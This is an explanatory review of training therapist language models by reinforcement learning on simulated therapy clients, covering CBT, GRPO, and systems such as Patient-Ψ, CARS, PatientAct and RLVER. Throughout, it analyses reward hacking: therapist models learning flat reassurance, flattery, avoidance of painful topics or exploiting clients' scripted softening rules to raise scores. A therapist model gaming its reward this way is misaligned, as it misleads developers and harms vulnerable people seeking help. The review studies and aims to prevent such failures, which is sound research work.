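# Training therapist models on simulated clients: how the model learns to exploit the client, and how to prevent and detect it

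## Simulated therapy clients and how a model is trained on them

A simulated therapy client is a language model that plays a person in therapy, with a history, beliefs and feelings that its developers specify. Researchers have built these clients for trainee therapists to practise on and, more recently, to train other language models as therapists. The model in training, called the therapist model, holds thousands of conversations with simulated clients, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and what the model learns depends on what the score measures. When the score is the client's own report of feeling better, the therapist model can learn phrasings that improve the report without being good therapy.

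### One client's chain of beliefs

Many simulated clients follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes it as the most extensively researched psychotherapy. CBT's premise is that a person's interpretation of an event shapes what they feel and do next. If a friend walks past without a greeting, someone who thinks "he hates me" feels upset and avoids the friend next time, while someone who thinks "he is in a hurry" carries on with the day. CBT therapists call these quick, unplanned interpretations automatic thoughts. Intermediate beliefs lie beneath them and consist of a person's rules, attitudes and assumptions. Core beliefs lie deepest and are global, rigid ideas about oneself and the world.

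*(Traditional) Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram Example* (Beck Institute, 2018) traces the chain from childhood experience to adult behaviour in a teaching case called Abe. Abe's father left when he was eleven, and his overburdened mother criticised him when he could not meet her expectations. As an adult he lost his job, divorced and became depressed. His core belief is that he is incompetent and a failure. An intermediate belief follows from it: if he asks for help, people will see how incompetent he is. When he considers asking his son to help revise his résumé, his automatic thought is that he should be able to do it on his own. He feels sad and does not ask. He therefore never finds out whether his son would think less of him, and he continues to believe he is incompetent.

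A therapist can start by testing the client's automatic thought. Judith Beck's *CBT Worksheet Packet* (2020) lists questions that ask what the evidence is for and against the thought, whether another explanation fits, what the worst, best and most realistic outcomes are, and what the client would tell a friend in the same position. In one completed worksheet, a client expects to be too nervous to speak at a job interview and so to lose the job. The client rates belief in this thought at 80% and anxiety at 75%. The client then writes that nerves were not a problem when talking to a new boss in the past, and that the most likely outcome is making several applications before getting an offer. Belief and anxiety both fall to 50%, which is sensible because the worry was partly true.

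How the client gets there matters as much as the number. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, argues that the purpose of Socratic questioning is to guide discovery, and that therapists who set out to change the client's mind have misunderstood it. Padesky's version has four stages: the therapist asks for information, listens, summarises in the client's own words, and then asks how the new information fits with the original belief. The usual mistake is "provided discovery", in which the therapist gives the client the conclusion. Waltman (2020), in *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning*, warns that a therapist who does this will repeat the same answer every week because the client does not absorb it. Waltman also warns against purely positive replacement thoughts, which make a client feel better but do not hold up when they do not fit the client's life.

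The research behind this advice is thin. Padesky cites one study in which Socratic questioning predicted symptom change from session to session in depression, after controlling for clients' ratings of their relationship with the therapist. A review, *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), found no research on how it affects patients' outcomes at the end of therapy. The preference for guided over provided discovery therefore rests largely on clinical experience. Most CBT clinicians would still apply this standard to a therapist model, and a score taken at the end of one conversation can easily miss whether the model guided the client to an insight or provided it.

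### From a diagram to a client that answers

Therapists record a chain like Abe's on a one-page form, the cognitive conceptualization diagram. Life history and core beliefs go at the top, followed by coping strategies and intermediate beliefs. Typical situations go along the bottom, each with its automatic thought, the meaning of that thought, the emotion and the behaviour. Beck advises therapists to start from the situations, reason back to the core belief, and treat each hypothesis as tentative until the client confirms it. Developers of simulated clients instead start with the core belief, which they write as a fact about the client, and the language model improvises from it.

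*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) made this conversion to train human therapists. Experts interviewed beforehand said that their training had not prepared them for real patients and that role-play with fellow students felt unrealistic. Two clinical psychologists then wrote 106 cognitive models, which are structured accounts of a client's beliefs, thoughts, feelings and behaviour in the format of the diagram. They invented the cases, drawing inspiration from summaries of real therapy transcripts. Each has eight parts and a single triggering situation. The developers gave GPT-4 one cognitive model and one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or eager to please. They instructed it to let the diagram guide its answers without ever mentioning it, and to reveal deeper concerns only gradually. A trainee interviewed this simulated client, filled in a diagram based on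 the conversation, and compared it with the original.

Twenty practitioners and 13 social work students each held two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with a plain GPT-4 client that had only a general description of depression or anxiety. The practitioners rated Patient-Ψ as more realistic, with an average score of 1.3 on a scale from −2 (favouring plain GPT-4) to 2 (favouring Patient-Ψ). They found plain GPT-4 too forthcoming, and one said it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". This fault is related to over-compliance, a simulated client's tendency to accept the therapist's framing sooner than a real client would. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to judge realism instead, both ranked the plain GPT-4 client above Patient-Ψ.

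These results don't fully support later uses of the method. Trainees and experts reported that practice would improve skill, but nobody measured whether it did. The more important limitation for those later uses is that the trainee's task was only to work out the client's beliefs, not to treat them. The practitioners' ratings are good evidence that the client is lifelike in an interview, but they don't show how fast its beliefs should shift when a therapist does good work.

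The method still spread quickly. The client prompt in *DiaCBT* (2025) has nearly the same wording. *CCD-CBT* (2026) uses the diagram as the client's true profile and hides it from the model playing the therapist. That model works from a second version of the diagram, which a separate control agent reconstructs and updates during the conversation. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) gives the client an extra diagram for the particular session and a preferred counsellor style, so that the client has reasons to resist.

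Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, took the Patient-Ψ clients and put a therapist model in the trainee's place. They used simulated clients because skill in therapy emerges over a whole conversation, so a developer cannot train it from isolated replies, and because people cannot score conversations continuously at the scale that training requires. Practising on real patients would also mean obtaining consent, managing risk and repeatedly exposing people to a model that is not yet competent. The volume alone rules out real patients, since the main training run used 4,480 client tasks with four conversations each, or nearly 18,000 conversations. To supply enough variety, Huang and colleagues automatically expanded the 106 original profiles to 13,093. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, which they equate to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. A normal course of CBT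 runs for about an hour a week over 8 to 12 weeks, so the training does not test whether a change lasts until the following week.

### One round of training

Huang and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. One round goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a client, say Abe with his résumé, and runs several separate conversations between him and the therapist model. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the conversations differ.
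2. A scorer gives each finished conversation a single number, the reward.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each conversation's reward. The difference is that conversation's advantage.
4. The trainer adjusts the therapist model so that the words it wrote in conversations with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words it wrote in conversations with a negative advantage become less likely.

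In its simplest form, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the advantage of conversation $i$ in a group of $G$ conversations with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

In an invented example, the reward is the number of points by which Abe's stated belief in "I should be able to do this on my own" falls during the conversation. Four conversations produce falls of 10, 20, 30 and 60 points. Subtracting the mean of 30 gives advantages of −20, −10, 0 and +30. In the first three conversations, the therapist model asked Abe questions. In the fourth, it told him flatly that he is competent and the thought is false. The update makes flat reassurance more likely, because the advantages depend only on how far the belief fell, not on how the model lowered it.

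Huang and colleagues give every word the therapist model wrote in a conversation the same advantage, so an update makes a careful opening question and a clumsy closing remark both more likely or both less likely. It takes many rounds of training to distinguish which of them earned the reward.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this biases training, because it gives questions different weights depending on how widely their rewards spread. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 18.7, and the best conversation gets an advantage of 1.6. If four other conversations had produced falls of 70, 70, 70 and 71 points, the best of those would get 1.7. A one-point difference, which could be chance variation in the client's answer, would therefore affect the therapist model's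 training slightly more than a real gap of 30 points. Leaving out the division removes this problem.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however bad the conversations were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about search tasks, and it also applies to a simulated client who reports the same improvement whatever the therapist model writes. Trainers also limit how much the model can change in a single round, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting version. Both measures slow the model's movement towards high rewards but don't change which conversations score highly.

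### Where the reward comes from

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models by separating the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy used in training. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that the scorer has rarely encountered, where its scores stop tracking quality. The reward can keep rising after this happens, so the reward curve alone doesn't reveal the change.

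Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the reward in a way that does not improve the therapy. The survey's definition is narrower because it requires the true objective to get worse. The wider definition is more useful for therapy, since a therapist model that learns to coax higher mood ratings out of a client without helping the client has wasted the client's time, even if it does no other harm.

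Three kinds of proxy are used. A client-reported reward is based on what the simulated client reports about itself, such as its mood, the strength of a belief, its satisfaction or a running emotion score. A transcript judge is a separate language model that scores the finished conversation against written criteria. Huang and colleagues, for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score CBT skills and deduct points for unsafe behaviour. A preference reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It is usually trained so that the larger the gap between two replies' scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one. It can then score new replies without a person reading them.

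A preference reward model can learn to reward surface features that people tended to approve of, such as an authoritative tone. A transcript judge misses problems that its underlying language model doesn't recognize. A client-reported reward depends on how readily the simulated client changes its answers, which the Patient-Ψ ratings did not cover.

With a client-reported reward, the simulated client is both the environment, because its replies determine what the therapist model has to respond to next, and the source of the reward. A sentence that sways the client's replies is then likely to sway the score too, and no second party checks either. In TherapyGym, the client, played by the small model Gemma3-4B, was only the environment, and a separate judge gave the score. Findings from TherapyGym therefore apply only partly to client-reported rewards, since the judge could mark down a therapist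 model that had merely talked the client into agreement. The client can still influence the score, however, because the judge also reads the client's lines, and a client who announces a breakthrough after one reassuring sentence may make the whole conversation look better than it was.

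## Building a simulated client that does not give in too easily

Simulated clients tend to improve too quickly. *When Clients Stop Following* describes clients who start out resistant, comply after a few turns and then repeat the counsellor's account of their problem, which makes the session look successful. It calls this pattern counsellor-following. *Feel the Difference?* (2025), a comparison of real and generated CBT sessions, found that generated clients' emotions shifted faster and more intensely than real clients' did.

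Over-compliance affects what simulated clients reveal as well as what they agree to. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gave four simulated clients the same case, an elderly woman with signs of depression after criticism at work and conflict with her partner. The Patient-Ψ client talked about "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn and proposed speaking up about something small by the seventh. The therapist had instructions not to teach techniques or push for insight, so the insight and the plan came mostly from the client.

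Simulated clients give in too easily partly because of the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that this training leaves a bias towards agreement that a prompt can't fully remove. They add that public counselling datasets contain little resistance, partly because curators filter out difficult exchanges to protect privacy. Another cause is that developers usually put the client's whole profile in the prompt, which makes the most painful memory available to the model from the first turn. When Sabour and colleagues switched their own client to a prompt containing the whole profile, human ratings of its resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78 out of 5.

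### What an agreeable client teaches

If Abe agrees with any warm sentence, flat reassurance lowers his stated belief roughly as much as careful questioning does, and sooner. Training may then teach the therapist model to avoid questions, since asking about a painful belief could upset him and reassurance never does.

Evidence from document editing suggests that agreeable partners can damage training. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help a simulated user revise a text. The simulated user could see a target version, and the reward was the final document's similarity to it. When the user was simply a prompted language model, training lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1. They attribute the drop to the prompted user's tendency to accept flawed edits and reveal the target too early. Training with a user fine-tuned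 to be more demanding raised the score to 34.6.

The damage did not occur in every task. In maths tutoring, training with the prompted user raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, and training with the fine-tuned user raised it only a little further, to 91.5%. The fine-tuning data came from a larger language model playing the user, although the paper describes its method as calibration to human behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulated user matters, but it does not show that human data fixed the problem.

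The same paper derives a limit on how far a simulated user can mislead training. Let $\delta_i$ be the average difference between the simulated and the real user's distribution of replies at turn $i$, $H$ the number of turns, and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward available at one turn. For a given model, the total expected reward with real users and with simulated users differs by at most

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i .$$

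Early errors count most because they change every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $55\delta$ for ten turns and $210\delta$ for twenty, so doubling the length almost quadruples the limit. This growth assumes a reward at every turn. With a single reward at the end of the conversation, as in TherapyGym, the limit grows only in proportion to length, by the same reasoning. Both limits are worst cases, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

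### A client with reasons to resist

*When Clients Stop Following*, from June 2026, introduced CARS (Cognitive Alignment and Resistance Simulator), a client whose resistance comes from its beliefs rather than from an instruction to be difficult. The researchers took cognitive models from the Patient-Ψ collection and used GPT-5.4 to expand them into life stories. They then added a second diagram with the client's beliefs about particular parts of a therapy session, such as setting an agenda, doing homework or changing a thought.

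In an invented example, Abe's second diagram contains the assumption "if I get the homework wrong, the therapist will see how incompetent I am". Before each reply, the language model playing Abe works through these steps:

1. It identifies the topic of the therapist's latest message, here the homework.
2. It checks whether the topic triggers a belief in the second diagram. If nothing matches, Abe follows the therapist's guidance and gradually talks about his background.
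3. If a belief matches, it compares the therapist's approach with that belief. "Why haven't you finished it?" confirms what Abe expects. "What got in the way?" does not.
4. If the approach confirms the belief, Abe reasons from it and becomes defensive or avoids the subject. If the therapist challenges the belief, explains something or otherwise acts against it, the model stops using the belief as its starting point. Abe's mood and the counselling style he prefers then shape his answer.
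5. It updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, sets Abe's goal for the turn, and writes at most two sentences. The score represents how positive and engaged Abe is in the conversation, and a very low score makes him end it.

Four CBT experts checked 120 CARS dialogues, in which four different language models played the client. They rated the client's resistance on a five-point scale. Across the models, the average ratings ranged from 3.37 to 4.05 for matching the intended type of resistance, and from 3.61 to 4.16 for sensible timing and strength. The experts also judged whether the client's emotion should have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the simulated client's emotion matched their judgment 74% to 81% of the time.

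These ratings are decent for a practice partner but less reassuring for a training reward, because even with the best model, the experts disagreed with how the emotion score moved nearly one time in five. The experts also judged each client against its profile and didn't compare it with real sessions. Their ratings are therefore evidence that the resistance is plausible, but not that it lasts as long as a real client's would.

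### High scores without much resistance

The researchers next tested 19 counsellor models on the same 30 CARS clients and on cooperative Patient-Ψ-style clients. Four were general-purpose models, 11 were existing counselling models, and four were versions of the researchers' own system, STREAMS. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated the conversations on clinical scales. On the scale for cognitive therapy skill, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 9.33, while the best existing counselling model scored 5.83.

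*When Clients Stop Following* attributes the general models' high scores to avoidance. When clients resisted, these models mostly explained psychology or asked for information, and their clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns. One client found "good" hard to define and compared it to a moving target. GPT-5.4 responded with an eloquent interpretation of the image, and the client remained just as vague. STREAMS asked the same client to rate how much the thought affected their work. The client objected that this sounded like the output metrics in the lab, so STREAMS dropped the rating and asked about recent events. The client then described the actual problem, which involved a colleague's new paper and a conclusion section the client was struggling to write.

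The numbers only partly fit this explanation. Clients openly resisted in 8% of turns with Gemini 3.1 and 26% with GPT-5.4, but in 43% with DeepSeek-v3.2 and 52% with MiniMax-M2.5. The rate was 23% with the main reinforcement-learning version of STREAMS, slightly below GPT-5.4's. A low rate can mean that a counsellor avoids difficult subjects or handles them well, so the evidence for avoidance comes from the mix of strategies and from reading transcripts.

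The researchers also argue that human ratings contradict the judge, but the four licensed practitioners rated only six models, none of them a general-purpose model used alone. Their favourite was a version of STREAMS in which GPT-5.4 wrote the replies, and the judge had also scored that version highest of the six for therapy skill. Avoidance remains a reasonable explanation, but the practitioners' ratings don't test it.

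DeepSeek-v3.2 was both the judge and every client in this comparison. A reply that gets its agreement as the client may also get a high score from it as the judge, so the score is not an independent check on the client. It scored its own counselling at 8.33, lower than that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, so it didn't simply favour its own replies.

To reduce the dependence on judges, the researchers proposed a metric called entropy-weighted time-step mutual information (EWTS-MI). It measures how closely the counsellor's replies depend on what the client has just said, with more weight on surprising client turns. If $x_t$ is the client's turn and $y_{t+1}$ the counsellor's next reply, then

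$$\text{EWTS-MI} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{pmi}(x_t; y_{t+1})}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = -\log_2 p(x_t).$$

Here pmi, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often the two turns occur together than chance would predict. A client turn with a probability of one half, perhaps "okay", has a weight of 1, while an objection with a probability of 1 in 32 has a weight of 5.

With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 again scored highest, at 1.15 against 0.79 for STREAMS. The researchers argue that GPT-5.4 was responsive in order to defuse resistance. If so, EWTS-MI can't distinguish a counsellor who works with an objection from one who smooths it over.

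### Training a counsellor on resistant clients

STREAMS divides the counsellor's job between two models. A small model, the Thinker, picks one of 15 strategies, such as encouragement, confrontation or eliciting automatic thoughts. A larger model, the Presenter, writes a reply that carries out the strategy. Both first learned from 2,000 dialogues that GPT-5.4 generated using about 80 cases of resistance from a CBT manual. The Thinker then trained by reinforcement learning with this reward:

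| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The client's emotion score rises | In proportion to the rise, up to +1 |
| The client's emotion score falls | In proportion to the fall, down to −1 |
| The session moves forward a stage | +0.5 |
| The session moves forward a stage while the emotion score is above 70 | +2.5 |
| Each step of deviation from the current stage | −0.1 |

The simulated client therefore controls more of the reward than is apparent from the first two rows. Completing ten stages earns 25 points when the emotion score is above 70 and 5 points when it is below. This could teach the Thinker to build a good relationship before starting difficult work, or equally to please the client early and then hurry through the agenda.

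An independent emotion classifier cross-checks the client's emotional improvement to guard against reward hacking. This should help when the client's score rises but its words remain gloomy. It is less likely to help when the therapist has talked the client into sounding cheerful, because the words and the score then both improve. The researchers don't compare training with and without the classifier, so its benefit is unknown. The short list of strategies may be the stronger protection because the Thinker doesn't write the replies, so it can't search for a particular phrase that raises the score, though it can still learn which strategies raise it.

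### Teaching the client motives or making it wait

*Beyond Compliance* builds a resistant client, ResistClient, by training the client model itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 searched 1,849 counselling sessions for remarks likely to provoke resistance, given the client's history, then rewrote the client's reply and up to three later turns. The developers fine-tuned a small model on the rewritten sessions and trained it to reason about its motives before speaking, by reflecting on the client's profile, assessing the situation and deciding how to react. The reward depended on experts' scores for each step and on whether the reply matched the decision.

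In full sessions with one counsellor model, ResistClient cooperated in 61% of its replies, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ. Counsellors rated ResistClient's realism at 2.39 out of 3 and Patient-Ψ's at 1.87. An earlier simulator that sets the client's receptivity to low cooperated in 62% of its replies, but its realism rating was only 2.01 because its resistance was repetitive, so cooperation rate alone is a poor target.

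The client also has to resist at the right moments. When Liu and colleagues only described the types of resistance in a prompt, the same small model resisted often, but just 37% of its resistance matched the reference annotations. After both stages of training, 70% did. The comparison favours ResistClient because the reference came from the same dataset it had learned from, which consisted of real sessions rewritten so that a language model supplied much of the resistance.

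PatientAct restricts what the simulated client can reveal, without changing the underlying model. Each memory in the client's profile has a trust threshold between 1.0 and 4.0. A childhood rejection, for example, might require much more trust than sleep problems. Trust starts at 2.5 and rises or falls by 0.25 or 0.5 when the therapist does something notably good or bad. If the therapist approaches a memory before trust reaches its threshold, the client is told only that the topic is uncomfortable, and might give a minimal answer, change the subject or become defensive.

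Annotators with a background in psychology compared PatientAct with three other simulators in 80 conversations, without knowing which was which. They rated the pace of PatientAct's disclosure at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.65 for the next best simulator, and its resistance at 3.82, against 3.15. Removing the trust thresholds lowered the disclosure rating to 3.22, which is good evidence that the thresholds slow the client's disclosure. But the therapist in these tests was deliberately gentle and was not learning, so the ratings don't show how well the client resists a therapist model that is being trained to get it to open up.

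The study also gives a reason not to tune clients to a language-model judge. When the developers removed the steps that choose the client's emotional reaction and behaviour, the judge rated the simpler client higher on all five measures, while the human annotators rated it lower on all five. Training against such a judge can also make the client too compliant again. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a simulator rewarded by a judge gave overly accommodating replies, with repeated affirmations and excessive politeness.

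### Learning from human conversations

Developers can also build the simulated person from records of how people behave. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces a better assistant. No one had shown this with real people for any of the therapy simulators above. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, including a language model instructed to role-play and the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. Separate judges gave the reward in every case.

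After the assistant was trained against the role-player, the judges' average score for its conversations with the role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred the trained version to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained against the role-player 57.3% of the time.

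Adding personas such as an impatient user to the role-play produced a better assistant on a benchmark of real user requests, but still a weaker one than the fine-tuned user did. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. The fine-tuned user's advantage is the best evidence here for using human data, although it was modest and the tasks were not therapy.

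Therapy transcripts are much harder to obtain than chatbot logs, but a developer can use them without training a model to imitate them. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a virtual patient whose disclosure follows a statistical model fitted to nearly 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy. The model estimates how a therapist's empathy and exploration change a patient's openness, and the virtual patient becomes guarded, moderately open or fully open based on that estimate. In 80 sessions with 20 clinicians and trainees, its disclosure rose with empathy and exploration, mostly with exploration, while the disclosure of a patient that relied on a prompt alone stayed flat. Of the therapy clients described here, this one's pace of disclosure is the best supported by evidence, but its developers built it to train people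 and did not test it in training a therapist model.

Human data can also help when simulated clients are too alike. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that patients simulated by 17 models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. Personas and larger models narrowed this gap but did not close it, and real symptom profiles also helped. Training on such patients may never expose a therapist model to unusual clients for whom its standard approach fails.

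### The client's rules can be learned too

If a simulated client softens according to fixed rules, a therapist model can learn to trigger those rules. PatientAct's prompt lists what raises the client's trust, including respecting the client's attempt to change the subject and naming something accurate that the client has not said. A significant gain adds 0.5 to the trust score, so three such turns raise it from 2.5 to its maximum of 4.0. A therapist model might learn to offer a change of subject whenever the client hesitates. This is sometimes good practice, but doing it every time would keep the conversation away from whatever the client needs to discuss.

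The rule in CARS is easier to exploit. The client stops reasoning from a triggered belief when the therapist challenges it, explains something or otherwise acts against it. Telling Abe flatly that he is competent acts against his belief, so the reassurance that CBT clinicians warn about could end his resistance. This rule could also help explain the general models' results. Their clients may have stayed cooperative partly because the models responded to resistance with explanations, and the prompt instructs the client to soften when the therapist explains.

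These are inferences from the prompts, since none of these studies looked for learned triggers. STREAMS did train on resistant clients, but both those clients and its resistant test clients came from CARS, so a learned trigger would have kept working in the test. *LOGIGEN* (2026) provides the nearest direct evidence. It found that agents trained on other tasks can exploit a simulated user's predictable phrasing.

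Fitting the rules to real therapy reduces the risk, because the behaviour that makes the simulated client open up is then at least associated with openness in real clients. Some risk remains because the therapists in those transcripts were not trying to maximise disclosure. A model that asks exploratory questions only because they raise its score may ask far more of them than any of those therapists did, and the fitted rules then can't be relied on to predict how a real client would respond.

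## Choosing which of the client's reports to reward

A developer who has built a convincing simulated client still has to choose which of its reports to use as the reward. Each report is a proxy for something that matters in therapy, but each can also be improved through a shortcut, which a therapist model may find before it learns to do therapy well.

| Report | What it should measure | Cheapest way to improve it |
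|---|---|---|
| Mood score | Whether the client feels better | Praise, comfort and avoiding painful subjects |
| Belief strength, 0 to 100 | How convinced the client is of one thought | Telling the client that the thought is false |
| Satisfaction | Whether the session met the client's needs | Agreeing, and keeping to topics the client likes |
| Alliance questionnaire | Trust, and agreement on goals and methods | Expressing liking and respect as often as possible |
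| Symptom questionnaire | How often symptoms occurred in recent weeks | Getting the client to announce a recovery |
| Later probe of the same belief | Whether a change lasts | Giving the client an answer to memorise and repeat |

The last column is mostly inference from what the questions ask, because few developers have trained a model on these reports.

### Moods, beliefs and questionnaires

Mood ratings are the easiest reports to collect. In ESConv, a set of 1,053 support conversations between people, the person seeking help rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a counselling agent on these conversations and on rewritten versions of them. For the rewritten versions, a language model suggested a better reply, a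 second model wrote the rest of the conversation, and a prompted model estimated the reward. The paper fine-tuned the second model on human conversations because ordinary prompted models were overly agreeable, which made the rewritten conversations turn out too well.

A belief rating is more specific than a mood rating, and CBT therapists already use it. But simulated clients' over-compliance makes the rating easy to move, and Sabour and colleagues observe that current simulated clients resolve their core problems within a single session. A larger fall in the rating isn't always better, either. For the client who feared a job interview, 50% was a sensible final rating, but a reward proportional to the fall would have been highest at zero. A developer could instead reward final ratings close to a level that the facts in the client's profile support, but someone would have to choose that level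 for every client.

Symptom questionnaires are poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single conversation. On the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, the client rates how often each symptom has bothered them over the last two weeks. A ten-minute conversation can't change that, so a lower score straight afterwards means only that the simulated client is describing the same two weeks differently.

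Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, therefore used symptom questionnaires only to write the client's profile. In their system, ClientCAST, the simulated client completes other questionnaires after the session about the session's outcome, the therapeutic alliance and the client's feelings. They built ClientCAST to assess language models as therapists, not to train them.

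Wang, Xiao and colleagues first tested their method on 300 counselling sessions between people, 213 good and 87 poor by the standards of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. A language model read each session and answered the questionnaires as the client. The outcome and alliance scores clearly separated the good sessions from the poor ones, but the scores for how positive the client felt did not. They consider this reasonable, since clients usually feel less positive in a session that explores a problem. Rewarding positive feelings would therefore have done little to train a therapist model to counsel as in the good sessions.

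The alliance score did better, but some of its questions would be risky to train on. Of its 52 items, 42 come from the Client Evaluation of Counselor Scale. Two of these ask whether the therapist challenged the client's contradictions and confronted their inconsistencies. ClientCAST lowers the score for a yes to either, and raises it if the therapist gave advice. A model trained on this score could lose points for helping Abe notice that his belief conflicts with his own experience, which is much of the purpose of Socratic questioning.

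A score that separates good human sessions from poor ones can also be unsafe to optimise, because the human therapists were not trying to raise it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues assessed four language models as therapists and found that their alliance scores were comparable to those of people, although the models did not handle emotions as a good therapist would. They used emotional words 1.27 to 2.16 times as often as human therapists and relied too heavily on stock phrases of sympathy.

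### RLVER and the final mood score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, is the most thorough published attempt to train on a client's own report. The name is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. Its simulated clients are people who want to talk to a friend about a problem. Each has a personality, a background story and a hidden intention, but no cognitive model. The therapist model is instructed to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The training method applies to therapy more directly than the conversations do.

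The clients come from an earlier system for testing language models, SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, introduced. After every reply, the language model playing the client answers four questions in writing. It states what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the client's purpose and hidden intention, what is going through the client's mind, and how the client feels about the reply. It then gives a number $\Delta_t$ between −10 and +10, which changes the emotion score $e_t$, a value from 0 to 100:

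$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The client's next message depends on the new score. At 100 the client says goodbye happily, and at a very low score it breaks off the conversation. The reward $r$ for the whole conversation depends only on $e_T$, the final score. This is an advantage for therapy because a question that upsets the client does not lower the reward if the client recovers before the end. But the client has little time to recover in a conversation of eight or ten turns.

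Wang, Ma and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios around eight hidden intentions. In training, 66 clients want to hear that they are not at fault, 57 want sincere praise, and 58 want advice that will help. The others want to reflect on themselves, have the problem critically analysed, understand other people's behaviour, receive deep empathy or have someone listen. Each background story also specifies which kinds of reply raise or lower the client's emotion.

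They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a separate model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing a group of conversations. Some versions wrote out a plan before each reply. The table gives each version's average final emotion score on the test scenarios and in "chit chat", where the simulated person wants an everyday conversation.

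| Model | Emotional support | Chit chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, no plan | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with plan | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| PPO, no plan | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with plan | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), for comparison | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The best version gained 66 points on emotional support, the kind of conversation it had trained on, and caught up with GPT-4o, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a very low score fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's mathematical ability hardly changed. On chit chat it gained only 24 points and was still 19 points behind GPT-4o. Part of what it learned was therefore specific to its training clients. The chit-chat gain is evidence that some of it was more general, though only for conversations with simulated people of the same design.

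DeepSeek-V3 simulated the client by default in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the same model scored how each reply made the client feel, so a phrase that DeepSeek-V3 overrates would raise both the training reward and the test score. The jump from 13.3 to 79.2 is strong evidence that the therapist model learned to raise the scores of clients simulated by DeepSeek-V3, but much weaker evidence that people would feel better after talking to it.

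### Do reasons and variety prevent exploitation?

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their design limits exploitation in two ways. The emotion score comes from written reasoning about a particular person, so it is easier to interpret than the output of a preference reward model. The clients also want different things, so no single preference dominates the reward. The paper also reports that the model did not raise its score simply by writing longer replies, and that it used more empathy as training went on.

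RLVER calls its rewards "verifiable", but they can't be checked the way a program checks a mathematical answer against the correct one. A language model carries out RLVER's fixed reasoning steps, and nothing checks its conclusions. The written reasoning would help a person who reads it to spot exploitation, but it doesn't stop the therapist model from being rewarded for exploiting the client. The steps also don't include judging whether a reply is good for the client. If a client who has behaved badly wants to hear that he did nothing wrong, telling him so fits his hidden intention, so a simulator working as designed should raise the score even though the reply is wrong.

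The evidence for the emotion score is mixed. SAGE reports a correlation of 0.82 between the score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established measure of the relationship between a client and a helper. But DeepSeek-V3, not a person, played the client, wrote its private thoughts, and rated those thoughts against the inventory's statements, so the correlation mainly shows that one model is consistent with itself.

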